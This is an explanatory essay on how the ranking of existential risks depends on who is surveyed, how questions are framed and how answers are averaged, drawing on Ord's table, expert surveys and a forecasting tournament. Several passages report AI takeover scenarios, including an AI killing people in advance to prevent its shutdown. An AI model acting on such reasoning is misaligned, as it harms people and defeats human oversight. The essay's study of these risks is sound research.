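# Does AI Stay First? How the Ranking of Existential Risks Depends on Who Is Asked, How They Are Asked and How Answers Are Averaged

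## What it means for AI to rank first

Researchers who study existential risk ask which events could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They compare asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some rank them by estimated probability. AI usually comes first, ahead of engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

Most readers meet this ranking through *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated how likely each source of risk was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Aird (2020), then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, gathered Ord's figures and many others into a public database. Ord's main figures are these, in three equivalent forms:

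| Source of risk | 1 in X | Percentage | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 1 to 29 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 1 to 29 |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 | 2% | 1 to 49 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 |
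| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 | 17% | 1 to 5 |

"Unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. The odds in the last column are the probability p that an event happens divided by the probability 1-p that it does not, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. For rare events, the odds nearly equal the probability. The three forms are mathematically equivalent, but people may react to them differently. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) said that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of extinction risk and 1 in a thousand feels like a high one.

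Ord's estimate for AI (1 in 10) is about three times the one for engineered pandemics (1 in 30) and a hundred times the one for nuclear war (1 in 1,000). The caption to the original table warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Within that margin, AI could fall to 1 in 30 while engineered pandemics rose to about 1 in 10, which would reverse their order. Nuclear war would still rank below AI, since three times 1 in 1,000 is only about 1 in 333.

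Even a factor of three may understate the uncertainty. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird found that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject and thought that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude might still be appropriate after years of research. In his talk *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, with no large change in any of the numbers.

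The AI row may also cover more than one risk. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions people gradually handing over more and more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. Aird could not tell which of these the 1 in 10 included. If all three were included and contributed equally, giving each its own row would produce three AI risks at about 1 in 30, level with engineered pandemics. The row for "other risks of human origin" combines dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, each of which would rank lower if listed separately.

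### One outcome and one date

Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents Ord's definition alongside Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covered both the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent and drastic reduction of its potential. An existential catastrophe can therefore be extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a lasting loss of control over the future.

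*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes cases that a count of extinctions alone would miss. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might cut the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Greaves argues that if extinction would be enormously bad, these outcomes could be similarly bad. But a definition that includes them is harder to apply in practice, because nobody living just after a takeover could be certain that it was permanent.

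Extinction is easier to define. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined it as a human population below 5,000. Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that the tournament defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that means some 800 million deaths.

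Other researchers set a far lower threshold for a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh's literature review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), cites a proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. In an expert study of AI risks, the University of Queensland (2026) defined the most severe level of harm as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. An event could meet the Queensland threshold with less than a hundredth of the deaths that the tournament required, so percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

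The choice of outcome also favors some sources of risk over others. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one modeling team's estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly because smoke would darken the sky and harvests would fail. Another team expects much less soot and milder effects. Five billion deaths would be about six times the tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe. Yet Ord kept the existential figure for nuclear war low because, with present arsenals, there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war to extinction, and no solid account of how it could end civilization permanently. By contrast, if AI systems took permanent control but left most people alive, the event would count as an existential catastrophe but would appear in neither of the tournament's two death counts.

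The ranking can also depend on the date by which risk is measured. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and the tournament's longest questions to 2100, which is one reason Hadshar gives for not comparing the two sets of figures directly. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, a 10% chance by 2120 would mean about 8% by 2100, so the date alone would change little. It matters much more when one danger already exists and another depends on technology that nobody has built. Suppose one source carries a risk of 0.01% a year from today, while a second carries none for ten years and 0.05% a year from then on. After five years the first has the higher cumulative risk, at 0.05% against zero, but after 75 years the second leads by about 3.2% to 0.7%.

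### Order, margin and accuracy

"AI comes first" can stand for three different claims: that AI has a higher probability than any other source of risk, that it leads by a wide margin, or that the number next to it is about right. People often slide from one to another, but evidence for the first need not support the last. Divide three of Ord's figures by a thousand:

| | Unaligned AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
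|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One thousandth of it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the lower row were true, Ord would have the right order and the right ratios, with AI three times as likely as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as likely as nuclear war, but each of his estimates would be a thousand times too high. Conversely, if Ord were exactly right about AI but the true figure for engineered pandemics were 1 in 5, his ranking would be wrong because engineered pandemics would belong above AI.

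James Fodor's 2020 reply to Ord comes close to the first case. Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over the coming century and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, and Aird includes both figures in the database. Fodor's AI estimate is 200 times lower than Ord's, but AI still ranks ahead of engineered pandemics, by a factor of 250 compared with three in Ord's estimates. The comparison is imperfect because Fodor's two estimates concern different outcomes and the one for AI covers a single pathway to disaster. Fodor also warned readers not to take either very seriously. Still, a critic can reject Ord's numbers almost entirely and rank AI above engineered pandemics.

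That happens only when the errors run in the same direction. Someone who underrates humanity's ability to cope with disasters of any kind may well overestimate every risk at once, and the order will then tend to stay the same. But an error confined to AI can change the order. If Ord's AI figure alone were divided by a thousand, it would drop to 1 in 10,000, below nuclear war and climate change and level with supervolcanoes.

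Errors of that second sort are likely because the rows rest on very different evidence. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a resulting estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact of that size in the coming century. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that natural dangers together pose an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, although some researchers doubt that this record applies to a fragile modern civilization. AI has no comparable record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line drawn through deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe existing systems and not the future ones that people worry about.

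The probability assigned to AI is therefore a matter of judgment. People in the field call their personal estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe p(doom), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine it. A p(doom) covers only AI, so it cannot be used to rank AI against other risks unless the same person estimates those too.

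Which of the three claims matters depends on the decision. A donor who has already decided to work on existential risk and is choosing between sources needs the margin. *A critique of The Precipice* gives a hypothetical example in which AI has a 1 in 6 chance of causing extinction and asteroids 1 in 100,000, so removing the AI risk would be worth about 17,000 times as much as removing the asteroid risk. The critique also says that Ord devotes hardly any effort to how tractable each risk is, which could shift priorities again. A government weighing AI policy against hospitals or schools needs the figure itself. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no forecast of extinction from AI is good enough for that purpose. Someone could fully accept this argument about accuracy and still think AI is the most likely of the candidates.

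### Who might know, and what can change

Ord chose the risks in his table, framed the question and answered it himself. Later studies have put similar questions to four kinds of respondent, none of whom is an obvious authority on every risk.

AI safety researchers and other existential risk researchers have spent the most time studying the scenarios. They know the arguments for how an AI system might escape control, and many have compared that danger with others. But they have also read one another's estimates, and Aird warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be very independent, so ten similar ones may tell us much less than ten separate investigations would.

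Domain experts specialize in one source of risk. A virologist may know how hard it is to make a pathogen both lethal and contagious, and a nuclear specialist may know how a crisis might escalate. But ranking risks requires comparing them across fields, and the virologist may be no better than any other educated person at judging whether AI is more dangerous than a pandemic.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. They are practiced at starting from how often similar events have happened and at distinguishing a 1% chance from a 3% one. Their record comes mostly from geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within about two years. Hadshar cautions that there is limited evidence that this accuracy carries over to technical subjects like AI, distant dates or unprecedented events.

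Most members of the public have none of this training. But a broad sample can include people who have lived through war, famine or the failure of institutions, and its makeup does not depend on who chose a career in existential risk. The public's answers are probably better evidence of what people fear than of how likely each danger is, and a pollster has to decide whether to ask about fear or likelihood.

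Researchers can combine several respondents' answers by taking the median, which is the middle answer when they are in order of size, or the ordinary mean, which is their sum divided by their number. The two are close on most everyday questions, but a few very high answers can raise the mean far above the median. Aird records that in July 2019, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median chance of 1% and a mean chance of 8% that no humans would be alive in 2100.

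A gap of that size can change which risk ranks first. Suppose five people put the risk from AI at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, and the risk from nuclear war at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Nuclear war has the higher median (2% against 1%), but AI has the higher mean (about 11% against 2.4%). Both averages are legitimate, but the median ignores how extreme the highest answer is, while the mean lets one worried person outweigh four calmer ones. Other averages, such as the geometric mean of odds, give very high answers less weight than the ordinary mean does.

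A claim that AI ranks first among existential risks has to hold up when any of four things changes. The first is who answers, since people who agree to respond may differ from those who decline. The second is the question, including its outcome, its date and the form of the answer. The third is the method used to average the answers. The fourth is who compiles the table, since compilers may disagree about which estimates to include and whether to give AI one row or several.

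## Tables and surveys made by existential risk researchers

Ord was not the first person to set these risks side by side. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. The participants received an informal questionnaire that asked for their best guess at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

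| Source of risk | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
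| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI tied for first at 5% with molecular nanotechnology weapons, which would depend on a still hypothetical ability to build machines atom by atom. War came next at 4%, but that row overlaps with others because it includes nuclear war and presumably any war fought with nanotechnology weapons. If the organizers had combined nanotechnology weapons and accidents in one row, nanotechnology would probably have tied with AI or finished slightly ahead.

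AI ranked much lower for smaller disasters. It tied for fifth with natural pandemics for a disaster that kills a billion people, and came seventh out of eight for one that kills a million. The median for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, as if respondents expected an AI disaster on that scale to go on to kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction. So AI ranked high for extinction because of how respondents pictured the worst case, not because they thought an AI disaster especially likely.

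The Oxford Martin School's short notice of the event, *Conference* (2008), describes a program that ranged from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to supernovae, nanotechnology and ecological disasters. Many participants therefore probably specialized in something other than AI, which makes the tie more interesting than it would be among AI researchers. But Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people replied or what they worked on. The questionnaire had no row for climate change or asteroids. Some respondents wrote these in, along with totalitarian world government, but without medians these risks cannot be ranked.

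Sandberg and Bostrom urged caution about their results. They left out blank answers, though some people may have left a blank to mean zero, and that could easily change a median. If five people answer 1%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 20%, the median is 5%, but if two others left a blank and meant zero, the true median is 3%. If more people did this for nanotechnology than for AI, or the reverse, the two risks' medians could differ instead of being tied. People also favor round numbers, so two medians of 5% may hide a real difference in opinion. And people tend to judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind, as they would after four days of talks about catastrophe.

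Sandberg's own blog post about the week, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), did not single out AI either. It lists the top concerns as bioweapons, nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence and disasters that nobody has thought of yet. Sandberg considered these risks low at the time but likely to grow, and warned that people asked for likelihoods may confuse probability with concern.

Nanotechnology has since fallen in the ranking. Ord's table groups it with several other dangers in a single row at 2%. The respondents and outcomes differ, so comparing the two figures does not measure a change in opinion, but no disaster or near miss had tested the earlier estimate before Ord made his. Estimates for a technology that does not yet exist can change greatly because of argument alone, and this was equally true of AI in 2008.

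### Who in Aird's database ranks anything

The 2008 medians are among the entries in Aird's database, which collects estimates of extinction, of existential catastrophe and of large losses in the value of humanity's future. Anyone could suggest additions, and Aird last updated the public copy on 1 May 2023. The version of May 2020 is small enough to count by hand. Leaving aside conditional estimates, such as the chance that a nuclear war would end civilization if one broke out, it contains the following:

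| Source of risk | Entries | Different authors or groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 9 |
| Pandemics and bioweapons | 9 | 5 |
| Nuclear war and terrorism | 9 | 8 |
| Natural hazards other than pandemics | 7 | 3 |
| Nanotechnology | 4 | 3 |
| Climate change | 4 | 3 |

Most of the people who gave the estimates work in or near the field. They include FHI researchers, staff of the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, and AI safety researchers such as Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Their estimates do not all measure the same thing. Shah's 5% covers only AI systems that work against humans, while Christiano's 10% is the share of the future's expected value that humanity loses by failing to align AI. Aird also quotes Christiano as saying, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

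Only four of the nine AI entries come from authors or groups that also gave a figure for another risk, so only these four can be used to rank AI. They are Ord's table, the 2008 survey, a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, and Fodor's reply to Ord.

| Author or group | AI | Highest figure for another source | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey | 5% | Nanotechnology weapons, 5% | Joint first |
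| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0 to 10% | Ecological catastrophe, 0.5% | Anywhere from first to last |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Engineered pandemics, 3.3% | First |
| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | Engineered pandemics, 0.0002% | First of two |

Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI is too wide to settle whether it ranks above ecological catastrophe. They estimated the chance that, within a hundred years, civilization would collapse and never recover or everyone would die. At the middle of their range, 5%, AI would be ten times as likely as ecological catastrophe to cause this. At 0.1%, it would be less likely. They also put nuclear war at 0.005% and synthetic biology at 0.0001%, which makes nuclear war 50 times as likely. Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war. These researchers therefore disagree about the order of the risks other than AI, and their ratios between these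 two risks differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

A table of risks that takes each row from a different author can show almost any ranking. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster, modeled the expected loss of humanity's future potential from full-scale nuclear war at about 0.29% a year. Over a century, that compounds to about 25%, well above Ord's 10% for AI. Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051% a year, or about 5% a century. Even that is 50 times Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, which combines a 5% chance of a full-scale war with a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential.

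Denkenberger's number deserves little weight by itself. For the consequences of a war, he relied on a survey that he sent to 31 researchers, and only seven people replied, including Denkenberger himself. But the comparison still matters to anyone who uses the database to rank risks. If the nuclear estimate comes from Denkenberger and the AI estimate from Ord, nuclear war ranks first only because the two estimates come from different authors.

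### Surveys about AI alone

Since 2020 the field's surveys have concentrated on AI. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 135 people at AI safety and governance organizations, of whom 75 answered. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%. It was about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. The questionnaire did not compare AI with pandemics or with nuclear war in general.

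It did show how much the AI row can contain. The researchers asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. They offered five scenarios:

- one hostile system that quickly takes over the world
- many systems that learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically
- systems that pursue easily measured goals until humans lose some of their control over the future
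- a war between humans that AI makes possible or worse
- deliberate misuse of AI

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each, and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. On a confidence scale from 0 to 6, the median respondent chose 2.

These medians give a rough idea of how AI would rank if its row were split by scenario. If the total risk from AI is 10% and one scenario accounts for an eighth of it, that scenario carries a risk of about 1.25%, which is below the conference's 2% for engineered pandemics and Ord's 3.3%. The three scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control had a combined median of 50%, which gives a risk of about 5% and would keep them above both pandemic estimates. Multiplying medians is crude, but it suggests that AI stays first as long as the compiler treats loss of control as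 one danger.

The war scenario explicitly included wars fought with nuclear weapons, as long as the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI. In a table like Ord's, such a war could go in either the AI row or the nuclear war row. If AI becomes part of how armies fight and how laboratories design organisms, more disasters will fit two rows, and the ranking will depend on which row the compiler chooses.

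A second survey followed in May 2021. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, FHI, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%, and answers ranged at least from 2% to 96%. The other question was how likely the same loss was as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%.

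The 30% includes futures in which humanity lives in comfort for millions of years but falls drastically short of what it might have achieved, although people sometimes quote it as a chance of extinction. One respondent noticed that the wording could cover a future far better than the present, and would have given a lower number if only destruction counted. Another said that an answer of 50% would drop to about 15% on a narrower reading. The question also had no end date, whereas Ord's 10% stops at 2120. Both survey questions concerned only AI.

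In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Aird pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2008 and 2020 ones, had produced notably lower figures on somewhat similar questions. A median from 44 insiders is evidently not a stable measure of what insiders think. The wording may explain part of the gap, but Aird listed several possible reasons and found none of them sufficient.

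The latest survey of AI safety leaders dates from February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes the summit as an invitation-only event for professionals who work directly or indirectly on existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs it, as part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

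That 25% covers any cause, because the organizers did not specify one. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, but an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that ended humanity would count too. One respondent expected full extinction to come mainly through events such as a nuclear war after civilization had collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, though it might not be bad for the future. The 25% is more comparable to Ord's total of 17% than to his 10% for AI, though the end dates differ by twenty years.

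The attendees did compare dangers when they said where the field should direct more or less of its resources. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more to go toward preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the attendees leaned slightly toward devoting less to takeover by misaligned AI. They did not necessarily think misaligned AI was the smaller danger, since the most likely danger can also be the best funded. One respondent mainly favored whatever seemed most neglected.

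### Skilled forecasters close to the field

Some high estimates of AI risk come from people who have not made a career in AI safety. Samotsvety (2022), a team of forecasters with strong records in tournaments, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. The FTX Foundation, then a large funder of existential risk work, had asked the team for forecasts on AI timelines and risk. Almost all of the team's forecasters had also given at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more.

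Samotsvety's 25% is two and a half times Ord's 10%. Ord put the chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance of losing control of the future if that happened at about 20%. Samotsvety gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Dividing 25% by 81% gives about a 31% chance of takeover if such AI arrives. Samotsvety's estimates were therefore higher on both counts, but more of the gap comes from its higher estimate that the technology will arrive. This split is approximate because the definitions do not match exactly.

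The forecast cannot show that AI ranks first, because it assumes that no other catastrophe happens before AI reaches the necessary level. If there were a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, for instance, the overall probability of takeover would be 22.5%. The forecasters also don't give a fully outside view, since six of the eleven had been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined the team. Their estimate is better evidence than another poll of AI safety staff would be, but the group had already been exposed to the same arguments.

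### How many separate judgments

Every source here that gives single figures for AI and for engineered pandemics or nuclear war puts AI higher. These sources are the 2008 survey, Ord and Fodor. Pamlin and Armstrong's range is consistent with that order but does not establish it. The sources disagree about how large the risk from AI is and which risk comes second.

Those four rankings are also not fully independent. Three came from FHI in Oxford, where Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord and Armstrong all worked. Fodor wrote the fourth to dispute Ord's figures, so his agreement about the order is stronger evidence, but he considered only two dangers, both from Ord's list.

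Ord's AI estimate also draws on other people's opinions. In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord defended the 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI partly on the ground that AI experts and the public gave similar answers. For the 20% chance of losing control, Ord pointed out that the people trying to align AI were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. AI safety researchers then answered the 2020 and 2021 surveys, so adding those results to Ord's table counts some of the same pessimism twice. Both surveys went to staff at MIRI, FHI, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and their 119 replies came from fewer than 119 people. Many respondents had presumably read Ord or Bostrom.

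Researchers who have all examined the same good argument should reach similar numbers, just as physicists do, but similar numbers don't show whether the argument was good or merely familiar. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard and colleagues review the methods behind such figures. They find that people in the field often cite claims from poorly applied methods even when more robust estimates exist. They recommend wider use of the Delphi technique, which none of the surveys here used. In this technique, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

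These four sources are better counted as two, the conference survey and Ord's table, with Fodor as a partial check on the table. The conference respondents had heard the same talks, but they answered twelve years before Ord's table, so they had fewer estimates for individual risks to anchor on. They ranked AI equal with nanotechnology weapons, which have no separate row in Ord's table.

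## A forecasting tournament that put the same questions to experts and generalists

Before 2022, the available rankings rested on the judgments of a few people, most of whom knew one another's work. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that many people cite Ord's table although it contains one person's forecasts, made without deep knowledge of every field in it. In the summer of 2021, Karger and Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant to ask a large group instead. In their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), everyone would judge the main risks for the same outcomes and dates, using the same long definitions.

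### How the tournament ran

The tournament lasted from June through October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In a post on the AI results, Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the tables in the same post show 88 superforecasters. The organizers closed the forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

About 500 people applied for the expert places, and research assistants screened them for expertise. The organizers took more experts on AI than on climate change, for instance, because the tournament had more questions about AI. The standard for experts was not always high. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students, according to Williams, who reports the results on biological risks. Karger calls the whole group a convenience sample, made up of people who were available and willing to spend four months on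 the project.

The participants went through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and the teams discussed and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

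Participants also explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Everyone had to answer the main questions about extinction and global catastrophe, and each person received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress and the future of democracy.

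The organizers asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, because they feared that a long debate about how a disease might kill everyone would produce dangerous ideas. Nobody had to defend those answers to a team, which is a reason to trust them less than the answers on AI and nuclear weapons.

Paying forecasters for accuracy is straightforward when a question resolves soon. The organizers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they actually believe. One common rule gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is q expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

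The formula is of little use for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Few people will change their answer for a bonus paid in 2100, and nobody could collect one after an extinction. Even if the bonus were paid immediately, it would be almost the same for different low forecasts. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% receives a penalty of about 0.00001 under this rule and a forecast of 3% receives about 0.0009, on a scale from 0 to 1.

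For the distant questions the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they scored well if those predictions were close. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), a technical report from the spring before the tournament, had argued for using this method on questions that nobody can check in time. The method assumes that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to think the question through carefully yourself. It fails if the people being predicted are careless. For example, someone asked to predict a random passerby's view of a complicated subject might sensibly write 50% without thinking about the subject any further.

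Karger described a test of reciprocal scoring to Rodriguez and Harris. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-run questions with checkable answers. One group received no reward for accuracy, another was paid for accuracy, and the third had to predict the superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. So reciprocal scoring can replace ordinary scoring on short-run questions, but the experiment cannot show whether it can do so on questions about 2100.

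According to Karger, participants were rewarded for predicting other people's answers, and the institute's headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, which were not rewarded. Hadshar, however, describes the long-run forecasts as incentivized. On Karger's account, the headline figures resemble ordinary survey answers in having no reward attached, though they come from people who had spent months on the subject.

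### Nuclear war leads for catastrophe and AI for extinction

The table shows the medians from the end of the tournament for catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans left). The pathogen figures come from the survey after the tournament and cover only 2100.

| Source of risk | Group | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
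|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
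| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids, solar flares and other causes outside human control | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Any cause | All experts | – | – | 20% | – | – | 6% |

Superforecasters ranked different risks first depending on whether the question was about catastrophe or extinction. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance. For extinction by 2100, they gave AI 0.38% and nuclear weapons 0.074%, which makes AI about five times as likely a cause. Because both rankings come from the same group of people, in one tournament, with one method of averaging, differences in who replied or who compiled the table cannot explain the reversal.

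The ranking also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, superforecasters put the risk from nuclear weapons at ten times the risk from AI (0.001% against 0.0001%), and they rank AI below even asteroids and other causes outside human control. For extinction by 2050, AI is ahead. For catastrophe, nuclear weapons lead at all three dates, but their lead over AI shrinks from a factor of 50 in 2030 to less than two in 2100. This pattern would make sense if superforecasters regard nuclear war as an existing danger and AI as one that still has to develop.

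The outcome matters so much because participants seem to have thought some kinds of catastrophe far more likely than others to kill everyone. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of that likelihood. For superforecasters it is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and under 1% for pathogens. For specialists it is 25% for AI and 7% for nuclear weapons. Dividing medians is crude, since different people may sit in the middle on each question, but the gap is large, and the 2008 conference survey had the same pattern.

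The teams' written arguments help explain this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that many participants thought it would be hard for a nuclear war to kill even a tenth of humanity. Very many weapons would have to hit cities, or the war would have to cause a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. Extinction would be harder still, because most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and some people live in places like the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. Participants disagreed sharply about how bad a nuclear winter would be. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would.

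Skeptics about AI made the same argument, that millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. But participants who were more worried about AI had replies that don't apply to nuclear war. They said an AI system might kill people in advance to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources that humans need to survive. It might also improve itself until it found methods nobody has thought of, and it might need to succeed only once. If those replies are right, remote islands offer much less protection against AI than against a war between countries that have no interest in the islands.

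The mechanisms the teams listed for AI included nuclear weapons and bioweapons, so the tournament's questions could overlap in the same way as the rows of Ord's table.

The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 from the causes in the table add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians of separate questions need not add up, and the 1% may be rounded. Taken at face value, though, the figures leave about 0.53% for causes outside the table, which together would rank above AI as a source of extinction risk.

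Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. The two are closer on nuclear war and natural causes, where Ord's ratio is 10 and the superforecasters' is 17. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, and disagree only about the absolute size, is therefore roughly right for nuclear and natural risks but wrong for AI and nuclear war. They also order the risks below AI differently. Ord ranks engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, but the superforecasters consider nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Part of this gap may arise because Ord's estimates cover a broader outcome than extinction.

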